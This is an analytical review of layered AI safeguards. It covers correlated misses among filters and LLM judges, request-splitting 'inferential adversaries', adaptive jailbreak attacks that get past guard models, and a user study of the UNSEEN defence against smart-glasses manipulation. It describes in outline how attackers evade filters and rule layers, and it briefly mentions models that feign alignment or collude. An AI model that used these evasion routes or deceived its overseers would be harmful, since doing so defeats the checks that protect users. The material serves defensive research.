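| Defence | Gradual escalation | Request split into parts | Attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| Granite Guardian (message filter) | 0% | 20% | 26% |
| All four gates | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Without the consistency gate | 0% | 4% | 16% |
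| Without the output gate | 4% | 16% | 32% |

The consistency gate follows the whole conversation, yet removing it changed the result by only one attack in 50 on each of the last two sets. Removing the output gate weakened the defense much more. The consistency gate did stop many conversations before the model had written an answer. But in these tests a good check on the answer prevented most of the harm, probably because the harmful content eventually appeared in one answer. The result might be different for the treasure hunt, where no single answer contains the secret.

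The system refused 8% of 120 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Each request was a single message, so the false alarm rate in long conversations is unknown. It could be high because each gate can raise a false alarm on every turn. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% per turn, 26% of harmless 30-turn conversations would be blocked.

Guida and colleagues went a little further than the others in testing adaptive attacks. They wrote 20 attacks aimed at specific gates, and the system stopped 18. Both failures involved requests split into parts. Twenty attempts by the system's own designers are a weak test compared with the searches of several hundred queries that Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences. The designers had also used some of the conversations in the main test to develop the gates' instructions, though results on new conversations were similar. They did not try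 to attack the small model behind the gates, which reads text that the attacker controls.

### Harm assembled from permitted answers

All these defences try to recognise an attack. They face a harder case when the developer would willingly give each answer to anyone. Glukhov and colleagues noted that people can split a forbidden request into permitted parts, and they call someone who combines the answers an *inferential adversary*. Such a person wants to know something and doesn't care whether the model ever states it, whereas a jailbreaker wants the model to produce a forbidden text.

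Information theory gives a way to measure this. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be in any of 16 rooms. The child's uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. Each yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining rooms, such as the answer to "Is it upstairs?", removes one bit. After one answer she still has eight possible rooms, which hardly seems like a leak, but after four she knows which room the treasure is in.

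For a secret *X* and answers *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, the total information is

*I*(*X*; *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n</sub>) = *I*(*X*; *A*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*X*; *A*<sub>2</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *I*(*X*; *A*<sub>n</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n−1</sub>).

Each term measures how much an answer reveals to someone who already has the earlier answers. Even if a filter limits every term to a small ε, the total can reach *n*ε after *n* questions. To cap the total, the service has to track how much it has already revealed and stop answering when the total reaches the limit.

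Such a budget also makes the guide less useful to honest visitors. To keep at least two rooms possible, the guide would have to stop after answering three well-chosen questions. It would then have to refuse a parent who asks which rooms are suitable for small children, if the answer would rule out one of the two. A larger budget would help both the parent and the child. Better training cannot remove this conflict, because the same fact is useful to both of them.

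The service also can't calculate the budget exactly, because how much an answer reveals depends on what the user already knows. A visitor who has heard that the treasure is behind a blue door can find it by asking where the blue door is, but the same answer doesn't help other visitors find it. For a real danger, such as a weapon, nobody has a list of 16 possibilities, and someone who has all the information may still lack the skill or materials to use it. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by making sure that no combination of permitted answers supplies one essential step, so that splitting the request doesn't help.

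A record of past answers works only if it covers all the questions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that criminals have already split forbidden tasks across separate sessions. A defence that checks only one conversation would miss the connection. A provider could link sessions from the same account, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat, but it could not link them to sessions with a competitor. If the child put two of her four questions to the museum's guide and two to an app that runs on another company's model, each company's records would still leave four possible rooms.

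## Whether stacked safeguards fail together

No filter tested so far stops every attack, so developers usually combine several. The museum might put one filter on the visitor's question and another on the guide's answer. The usual argument is that if each filter misses 10% of attacks, only 10% of that 10%, or 1% of all attacks, will get past both.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies this argument to three layers with invented miss rates. A model that refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input filter that catches 70% and an output filter that catches 50% together let through 6% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). The same layers let through 42% of indirect injections, partly because the input filter checks the user's message but not the documents the model retrieves.

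The argument also assumes that the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that the first has already missed, not 10% of all attacks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same cases, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

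### The exact joint miss rate

Suppose two safeguards check the same attacks and miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of them. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is the joint miss rate minus *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

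joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The multiplication argument is the special case in which ρ is zero. For two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
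| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

When two filters' failures are correlated, the second adds less protection, but it still helps unless it misses every attack that the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter still catches nearly half of the attacks that the first one misses. A developer who expected 1% of attacks to get through both filters would see more than 5% get through, which is still far fewer than with one filter.

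Even when the correlation between two safeguards' failures is well below 1, the weaker one may catch nothing that the better one misses. The attacks that both miss cannot outnumber those that the better one misses, which limits the correlation when their miss rates differ. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other 40%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.41, reached when the weaker safeguard misses every attack that the better one misses.

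The formula is exact only when both safeguards check the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that real stacks often break this condition because the safeguards run in sequence, and one may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it.

### Lessons from redundant software

Engineers once had similar hopes for redundant software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong.

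In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

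If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the mistake made the second one fail.

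Engineers call a single cause that defeats several components a *common-cause failure*. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. The students in their experiment had no such physical link and were told not to discuss the work. One possible explanation for their shared mistakes is that some parts of any problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

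Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claims only that redundancy may bring less reliability than multiplying failure probabilities predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached much the same view in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that using different versions brings some benefit, but no agreement on how much, and they considered the assumption that versions fail independently untenable.

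Their review describes each program as having a *failure set*, the inputs on which it goes wrong. Two versions fail together when an input lies in the overlap of their failure sets. For a reactor or an aircraft, the chance of this depends on which inputs normal operation produces. An attacker, however, can choose inputs and search for the overlap, so even a tiny overlap may be enough to make both versions fail.

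Differences in difficulty are sufficient to make independently built programs fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a safeguard misses case *x*, and suppose that two safeguards fail independently on any given case. Their joint miss rate is then the average of θ², which is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplication gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard.

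Suppose half the attacks on the museum's guide are in English, and each of two filters misses 5% of them. The other half are in Telugu typed in Latin letters, and each filter misses 35% of them. Each filter misses 20% overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 4%. The true rate is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², about 6.3%, even though the filters don't affect each other. Darapaneni and her co-workers warn of this weakness in systems used in India, and add that layers built from the same family of models are also likely to fail together.

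Filters are more like tools for finding software faults than like the software itself. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues find in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that, for such tools too, the value of a combination depends on how good each technique is and on the dependence between them.

Testing cannot settle whether very reliable safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If two safeguards each missed one attack in 10,000 and failed independently, both would miss the same attack once in 100 million attacks. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 300 million attacks without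 a joint miss.

### Rules and judges

Current AI safeguards miss far more than that, so researchers can measure how often they fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's database or publishing a password.

One safeguard was a *rule layer* of 174 text patterns and no language model. The others were *judges*, general chat models that read the proposed action and returned a verdict. The table shows the rule layer paired with one judge, and that judge paired with a second judge.

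| Pair | Miss rates | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

For the rule layer and the judge, multiplication works almost perfectly. For the two judges, it understates the joint misses by a factor of nearly five. Solving the formula for the judges' correlation gives

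ρ = (0.0518 − 0.1054²) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) ≈ 0.43.

The same calculation for the rule layer and the judge gives about −0.02.

Yang also converts each result into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Each of these imaginary layers misses attacks at the pair's typical rate *g* = √(*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>), so *n* of them would jointly miss *g*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to the observed rate gives

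*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln *g*.

The two judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (*n* = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054; 95% interval 1.16 to 1.49). The rule layer and one judge together are equivalent to about 2.1 (*n* = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188; 95% interval 1.72 to 2.48). The intervals do not overlap.

The second judge is still useful. Each judge alone missed 59 actions, and the second caught 30 of the 59 that the first missed. An independent safeguard that missed 49% of all attacks would have added as much protection. A developer who compared the two by accuracy alone would choose the second judge, even though it requires another model and might add no more protection than a cheap, mediocre rule layer.

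Yang found other cases in which a safeguard's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, yet caught a few that the judges had missed.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang paired an OpenAI judge with a DeepSeek judge and got about 1.3 equivalent layers, within the range for judges from a single company.

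The miss rate also depends on whether researchers count a request for human review as a catch. A judge may request review instead of blocking an action, and the OpenAI judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of them if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The right choice depends on whether someone is available to do the review. The 13.4% and 10.5% rates above count requests for review as catches, while the cloud-rule figures do not.

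The rule layer had some advantages in this test because Yang's own project built it, tuned it on one of the three collections of actions, and added rules after another exposed gaps. In the third collection, which covered areas the rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, it missed 431 of 558, and its pairs with judges fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang therefore reports only that the main test detected no correlation between rules and judges, not that they are independent. A planned statistical test of independence failed.

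Most importantly, no attacker adapted to any of these safeguards. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write harmful actions that match none of them. The rule layer would miss all of them, leaving only the judge to catch them. The figure of two equivalent layers therefore applies only to a fixed set of dangerous actions.

### Seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed did let the attacker adapt. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. The safeguards were a filter for improbable wording, a check for unusual characters, two activation probes, a *guard model* trained to classify prompts and answers, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that alters several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. The main attack repeatedly recombined stock sentences around each of 100 harmful requests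 and kept the versions that worked best. It succeeded on undefended Vicuna 74% of the time.

An experiment like this can answer three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | Test | Result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same requests vulnerable? | A separate attack on each safeguard | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards other than the guard model |
| Do safeguards miss the same inputs? | The same 800 prompts for every safeguard | Four of the seven barely changed the outcome |
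| Can an attacker defeat the whole stack? | An attack on the assembled system | 57% success without the guard model, 2% with it |

Two filters can be vulnerable to the same request without both missing the same wording of it. Suppose an attacker gets a request for advice on fraud past one filter by writing very fluently, and past another by inventing a harmless purpose. Each filter might have blocked the wording that got past the other, so the two together could still stop the attacker. The correlation in the joint-miss formula therefore has to be measured by running the same inputs through both filters, and can't be calculated from a list of requests to which each is vulnerable.

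Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards do not by themselves show a common weakness, because Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from two attacks on the same undefended model. They ran the same attack on undefended Vicuna three times with different random choices. The lists of requests that succeeded had an average correlation of 0.620, with correlations between runs ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model exceeded that average, by at most 0.026.

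The safeguards are still not independent, because a correlation near 0.6 is far from zero. But much of their agreement would exist anyway, since some requests are easier than others to get past Vicuna. Reporting only the correlations between safeguards would have made this agreement look like an effect of the safeguards.

The test on shared inputs can mislead in a similar way. The filter for improbable wording and one of the probes had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both missed the same attacks. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have resisted nearly all of the blocked ones anyway. Researchers can detect both problems by also running the prompts on the undefended model.

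Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six safeguards, which excluded the guard model, and 57.3% of attempts succeeded. The best of the six alone had allowed 64.7%. The predicted rate for the stack was 47.3%, the share of requests that had got past all six safeguards when each was attacked separately, so the stack was weaker than expected. The researchers attribute the difference to interactions between safeguards.

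Luck could explain much of it, however. An attack that works 74% of the time may fail on one run and succeed on the next. For two runs against undefended Vicuna, the formula gives

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

Even with no safeguard, counting only requests that succeed both times would reduce the apparent success rate by seven percentage points. For the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled and attacked, the prediction and the result differed by 6.7 to 8.7 points. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines separate test results in this way will overestimate how well the stack works.

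The guard model accounted for nearly all of the protection in the full stack. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven safeguards and 3% against the guard model alone. But a second attack, in which a language model read each reply and rewrote the request, got past the guard model 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. The first attack surrounded a harmful request with sentences that the guard model classified as typical of a jailbreak, whereas the second made the request itself look harmless.

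The 19% is more worrying than it looks, because the second attack succeeded on undefended Vicuna only 22% of the time. Most of its failures therefore probably had little to do with the guard model. The comparison slightly understates the guard model's effect, since attacks on defended systems started from prompts that had worked without a defence and then searched further. Still, the safeguard that looked indispensable under one attack did little against another. Any estimate of how safeguards combine applies to a particular stack, attacker and protected model, and changing any of the three can make it wrong.

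The method also works badly when few attacks succeed. The guard model's correlations with the other six safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11, but it missed so few of the first attack's prompts that these figures are weak evidence of whether it shares their weaknesses. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded so rarely against the undefended model that correlations between repeat runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for a useful comparison. The study also covers only single-message jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how these safeguards would combine against prompt injection or a long conversation. *STACK* showed that newer pipelines can have joint weaknesses too.

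### What stacking does to harmless requests

A stack refuses a harmless request if any one of its safeguards does. For two safeguards with false refusal rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the combined rate is *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> minus the share that both refuse, so overlap helps honest users. If the museum's two filters both refuse the same innocent question, rather than two different ones, the visitor loses one answer instead of two.

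Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Each safeguard refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts, and 60 were refused by at least one. Independent refusals at the same rates would have covered about 81 prompts, so by this measure overlap spared about 21 harmless prompts from refusal.

The assembled stack refused all 60 prompts it was expected to refuse and 23 more that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83. The extra refusals came from the combined effects of safeguards that change the prompt or the way the model answers it. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts.

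These prompts are harder than ordinary questions, and undefended Vicuna already refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second, so a normal museum visitor would probably be refused less often. But a developer still has to measure false refusals on the finished stack, because five of the seven safeguards left the first attack's success rate roughly unchanged, yet several of them refused many harmless requests.

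### Hard cases or similar safeguards

If two judges miss the same attacks because they share a blind spot, adding a safeguard that works differently should help. But if the attacks are hard for any safeguard to recognise, the added one may miss them too.

Researchers can't measure a case's difficulty directly, so they usually estimate it from how often other safeguards, or the undefended model, fail on that case. But if all the safeguards share a blind spot, they will all fail on the cases in it, and those cases will look difficult. Correcting for difficulty then removes part of the shared weakness that the researchers wanted to find.

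Yang found that difficulty explained different shares of the same judges' joint misses depending on how it was measured. When Yang used the other two judges to measure difficulty, it explained 54% of the joint misses beyond the number predicted by multiplying the individual miss rates. When Yang added the rule layer to the measure, the share fell to 32%. With requests for review counted as misses, the two shares were 62% and 48%.

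Alotaibi and Ahmed instead measured difficulty on the undefended model. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. Under their second attack on Vicuna, the figure was 48%. The proportion evidently depends on the model and the attacker, so a developer can't apply a published figure to a different system.

Yang also tested one possible cause of shared failures, that disguised commands fool all judges in the same way. If they did, two judges should miss disguised commands together more often than undisguised ones of similar difficulty, but they did so less often. The test of the most heavily disguised commands involved at most three joint misses, so it rules out only a strong effect. Researchers can rarely trace a large model's mistake as precisely as Knight and Leveson could when they opened their students' programs and found the line that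 ignored a 180-degree angle.

Some cases are difficult because no safeguard in the stack has the necessary information, as with the museum guide's directions after somebody has moved the sign. Two filters would both fail in such a case, and statistically this would count as shared difficulty.

In one of Yang's comparisons, the DeepSeek judge failed to stop seven of the 87 dangerous actions in the third collection when it received only the action itself. When it also received a description written by a person, it stopped all 87. The judge had not changed, so it had missed those seven because it lacked information. A real system wouldn't have these descriptions, however, because they often named the threat.

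### Shared failures in safety training

Safeguards can fail together even before a developer adds any filter. Dung and Mai examined seven methods for keeping highly capable AI systems safe, most of which change how a model is trained. They checked these methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, or tasks on which judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

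Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI model. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback is exposed to five of the seven conditions. The other two methods are exposed to the same five, and also to possible collusion between AI systems. A company that used all three would therefore have fewer independent protections than it seemed to have.

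Other combinations look better, such as *representation engineering* with debate. Representation engineering identifies and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai consider it vulnerable to only two conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation from training. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but debate has several other weaknesses. The two methods share only the risk that good behaviour in training won't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai suggest that research should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods.

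That advice is consistent with the arithmetic of Yang's second judge, but Dung and Mai base it on the design of each method, not on measured failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory. For one method, their text and summary table are inconsistent on two of the conditions. Two methods that share a condition might also fail on different occasions when it arises, so seven shared entries in a table would not imply that their failures have a correlation of 1. The analysis is most useful as a list of common causes to test for.

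### Sensor controls and model controls

Neither Yang's study nor Alotaibi and Ahmed's included a safeguard at the sensing layer. All of Yang's safeguards read the text of an action, and all seven of Alotaibi and Ahmed's protect a model from a written prompt. Research on sensor fusion has shown that a single cause can mislead both a camera and a lidar, but it covers only failures shared between sensors. None of these studies measured how often a sensor safeguard and a model safeguard fail together.

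An ordinary camera permission, once granted, lets through any picture of a card with hidden instructions, so its miss rate on that attack is 100%. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the square root in the joint-miss formula is zero, and the joint miss rate equals *p*<sub>2</sub>, the miss rate of the model's own defences. A developer who counted the permission as one of two layers would therefore overstate the system's protection against this attack.

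A recogniser that passes on only the names of objects is more selective, so its failures could correlate meaningfully with those of a filter. To measure this correlation, researchers would have to present the same physical scenes to each control alone, both together and the unprotected system, and then let an attacker adapt to the combination. The two controls work very differently, and Yang's rule layer gives some reason to expect this difference to help.

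But a recogniser also changes what the filter receives. Suppose a prankster has swapped the label on the astrolabe's case, and the recogniser reads the false label and reports "sundial, case 14". A filter with access to the picture might have detected that the object and label didn't match, but a filter that receives only that text has nothing to compare it with.

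## A user study of one defence covering all three layers

Yu and colleagues tested a defence that combines sensor, model and output controls in a user study. The defence, UNSEEN, published in April 2026, is meant to stop manipulation assisted by smart glasses. The attacker's glasses capture a stranger's face and voice during a conversation, and a language model identifies the stranger, compiles a profile from public sources and suggests what to say to win their trust. The attacker later exploits that trust, for example to get the stranger to open a fraudulent link.

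Suppose a con artist meets a nurse, and his smart glasses show him where she works and that she sings in a choir. A defence that covers only one layer should do worst when every piece of information is ordinary, as it is here.

### A gate on the glasses

The first control runs on the glasses. Software finds a face in the camera image, crops and straightens it, and uses a small neural network to turn it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person. It then compares this embedding *z* with the stored embeddings *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> of people who have enrolled. The gate releases the face to the rest of the system only if the best match reaches a threshold τ:

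max<sub>i</sub> cos(*z*, *w*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ τ,

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. Unlike an app-level permission, this rule depends on who is in view.

If τ is low, the gate accepts strangers who merely resemble somebody on the list. If τ is high, it rejects enrolled people who stand in poor light or turn their heads. Yu and colleagues propose choosing the τ that minimises

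λ × FAR + (1 − λ) × FRR,

where FAR is the false accept rate, FRR is the false reject rate and λ expresses how much worse a false accept is. The check must also finish within a time limit.

They do not report either error rate for their gate. Even a small false accept rate adds up when many faces are enrolled. If a stranger has a 0.1% chance of matching any one enrolled face, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching at least one of 200 is about 18%. Errors may also be more common for some groups than others. InsightFace, which supplies the gate's face model, publishes accuracy scores for a larger model in the same family, ranging from 94.70 for Caucasian faces to 74.96 for East Asian faces.

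The description of the gate also leaves unclear whose faces it protects. Yu and colleagues call the list a whitelist and write that only authorised identities can pass, which suggests that strangers' faces never leave the glasses. But they also call each stored face a "protected identity template". If the people on the list are the ones who want protection, the rule as written would release their faces and withhold everyone else's.

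A developer could reverse the rule, but that would change who is protected. A list of permitted faces would protect the nurse even if she had never heard of UNSEEN, whereas a list of protected faces would help her only if she had enrolled, and every pair of glasses would need access to the face data of everyone who had. Reversing the rule would also change which error is more harmful. A false accept exposes a stranger if the list contains permitted faces. If it contains protected faces, a false accept only hides somebody unnecessarily, and the harm comes from missed matches. Choosing a sensible λ therefore requires knowing which list is in use.

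### Making a model forget someone

The second control is *unlearning*, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces certain information. UNSEEN's version starts with two sets of examples, one about the person to forget and one about people the model should still recognise.

The procedure first looks for the weights that matter most to the first set. In the part of the model that processes images, the score for weight θ<sub>i</sub> is roughly

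½ *F*<sub>ii</sub> θ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Here *F*<sub>ii</sub> is the average squared gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error on those examples responds to a change in the weight. The score estimates how much the error would grow if the weight were set to zero. The researchers average the score over scaled-down copies of the model so that no single outlier dominates. They use a related score for the part that connects images to text.

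They then freeze the original weights and attach a small correction to the highest-scoring neurons, perhaps 1% of the total. The correction starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Training adjusts it to reduce

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + β*L*<sub>retain</sub>.

The first term pushes the model's internal representation of the forgotten person towards a random direction. The second keeps the model's representation of the other people close to the original. β sets the balance between the two terms. Afterwards the researchers merge the correction into the weights, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

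As evidence that this works, Yu and colleagues plot the representations of one forgotten and one retained identity in two dimensions. The forgotten person's points scatter while the other person's stay in place. This shows that the representations moved, but it cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that reconstructing the forgotten identity would be computationally infeasible. They did not try to recover anything from the representations, and they give no figures for how often the altered model still produces a forgotten person's profile.

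### A guard on the output

The third control checks each suggestion before it reaches the wearer. Like the conversation-level defences described earlier, it keeps a record, in this case of the dialogue so far, a privacy risk score between 0 and 1, and information about consent and protection. The control identifies the people mentioned in the suggestion. If any of them is protected, it substitutes a safe message. If nobody is protected but the risk score exceeds a threshold, it removes sensitive details. Otherwise, it lets the suggestion through. Both the risk score and the threshold change during the conversation.

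A guard that searched only for names would miss "the nurse from the children's ward who sings in the choir". UNSEEN therefore also compares profiles. For each protected person *e*, it combines the similarity of visual features with that of text:

sim(*q*, *e*) = α cos(*q*<sub>visual</sub>, *e*<sub>visual</sub>) + (1 − α) cos(*q*<sub>text</sub>, *e*<sub>text</sub>),

where *q* is a profile drawn from the current conversation and α is the weight on the visual part. A high enough similarity counts as a match even if no name appears.

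Yu and colleagues write that this design guarantees no protected identity appears in the output. The guarantee holds only if the software recognises every reference to a protected person. The researchers do not report how often it misses a reference or blocks a harmless suggestion.

All three controls depend on knowing whom to protect. The guard's visual comparison also resembles the gate's, so a bad photograph could defeat both, which would be a common-cause failure in the previous section's terms.

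### What participants said they would do

The study had 60 participants, 28 men and 32 women, with an average age of 34. They took turns as attacker and target in settings such as coffee shops and networking events. Each took part in six conditions: ordinary conversation, the undefended attack, full UNSEEN, and each of the three controls alone. This gave 360 conversations in total.

After a conversation, participants rated from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) how likely they were to take each of four actions that a fraudster might want. The last two columns of the table show two measures of the same change.

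| Action | Undefended attack | Full UNSEEN | Fall as a share of the score | Fall as a share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a photo link | 4.30 | 1.67 | 61% | 80% |
| Add the person on a social app | 4.37 | 1.63 | 63% | 81% |
| Open a text message | 4.32 | 1.68 | 61% | 80% |
| Answer a phone call | 4.18 | 1.62 | 61% | 81% |

Yu and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of at least 61%. For the photo link, that is (4.30 − 1.67) / 4.30. But the lowest possible score is 1, so this calculation would give a reduction of only 77% even if every participant had chosen "very unlikely". Measured from the bottom of the scale, the reduction is (4.30 − 1.67) / (4.30 − 1), or 80%.

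Neither percentage measures real compliance, because the researchers asked people what they would do and did not count who opened a link. The change in the answers is easier to interpret. After the undefended attack, 93.3% of participants said they were likely or very likely to open the photo link. With UNSEEN, nobody said so, and nobody chose the neutral answer for any of the four actions.

Such answers are easy to mistake for behaviour. *SEAR* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents data on the attack that UNSEEN is meant to stop. Its abstract describes the 93.3% as "phishing link clicks", but participants were asked whether they would open a photo link from the other person. Someone who has just chatted with a fellow volunteer in an approved study has good reason to say yes, but might still hesitate over a real link from a near-stranger.

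The undefended scores probably come from an earlier experiment. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack on 60 people a year before. Its participants had the same average age, age range and split between men and women, and they gave "definitely" and "probably" answers in the same proportions for all four actions, to the decimal (for the photo link, 40% and 53.3%). Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same proportions by chance.

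If Yu and colleagues did reuse those answers, they compared sessions held at different times, and anything else that changed between the sessions could have contributed to the fall. For example, participants alternated between the two roles, so a target who had already played the attacker would know what the glasses were for and might be more suspicious in later conversations.

### The missing comparison with ordinary conversation

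Yu and colleagues do not report how willing participants were to open a link after ordinary conversation, one of the six conditions. Readers need that result to judge a defence against manipulation, because it shows how people respond when nobody has technological help. They also asked participants about trust before and after each conversation but do not report the answers.

A companion paper, *PhySE* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial substitute. Its 60 participants rated their experience of several kinds of conversation, apparently using the same question that the UNSEEN study used to compare its conditions. Ordinary conversation scored 3.03 and the undefended attack scored 4.73. With full UNSEEN, the score was 1.12. For a mean that low, at least 53 of 60 participants must have given the lowest possible rating.

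A defence that only cancelled the attacker's advantage should bring the score back to about 3. In *PhySE*, disabling either of the two main components of a newer attack lowered the score to about that level (2.93 and 3.00). UNSEEN pushed the score far lower, so it seems to have made the conversations unpleasant, perhaps through long pauses or because the attacker kept receiving unusable suggestions. Yu and colleagues regard this as desirable because manipulation relies on the target feeling comfortable. Participants also rated conversations with UNSEEN as less natural and less sincere.

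But a real con artist whose glasses were spoiling the conversation could take them off and keep talking, so the score for ordinary conversation, 3.03, is a better estimate of what he would be left with. Measured from the bottom of the scale, a return to 3.03 would remove about 46% of the attack's score, whereas the reported fall to 1.12 removes 97%. The 46% is only a rough guide because it combines results from two papers and is based on how people rated a conversation, not on what they would do afterwards.

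The study had no condition in which an honest wearer used the glasses, for example to be reminded of the name of a colleague who had agreed to this. The low ratings therefore can't show whether UNSEEN specifically stops manipulation or makes the glasses bad at helping any wearer in conversation.

### Which of the three parts did the work

Yu and colleagues use the same experience rating to estimate what each control contributed. They give these scores:

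| Condition, as the results describe it | Mean score | Fall as a share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.73 | 0% |
| Gate removed | 2.22 | 67% |
| Unlearning removed | 1.70 | 81% |
| Output guard removed | 1.60 | 84% |
| Full UNSEEN | 1.12 | 97% |

The labels do not match the study's list of conditions. The last three conditions each have only one control switched on in the list, but only one switched off in the results.

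If the results are labelled correctly, the gate is the most valuable control, because the attack's score rises most without it. Any two controls would remove most of the score, and the third would reduce it further. This could support the paper's main argument, that a defence at one stage leaves the attacker with other ways through. If instead the list is correct and 2.22 is the score with only the gate in place, the gate is the weakest of the three. Each control alone would then have removed at least two-thirds of the attack's score, which would weaken that argument.

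The order of the two closest scores, 1.60 and 1.70, is uncertain under either reading. The study had 60 participants, and the scores' standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.56. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.10.

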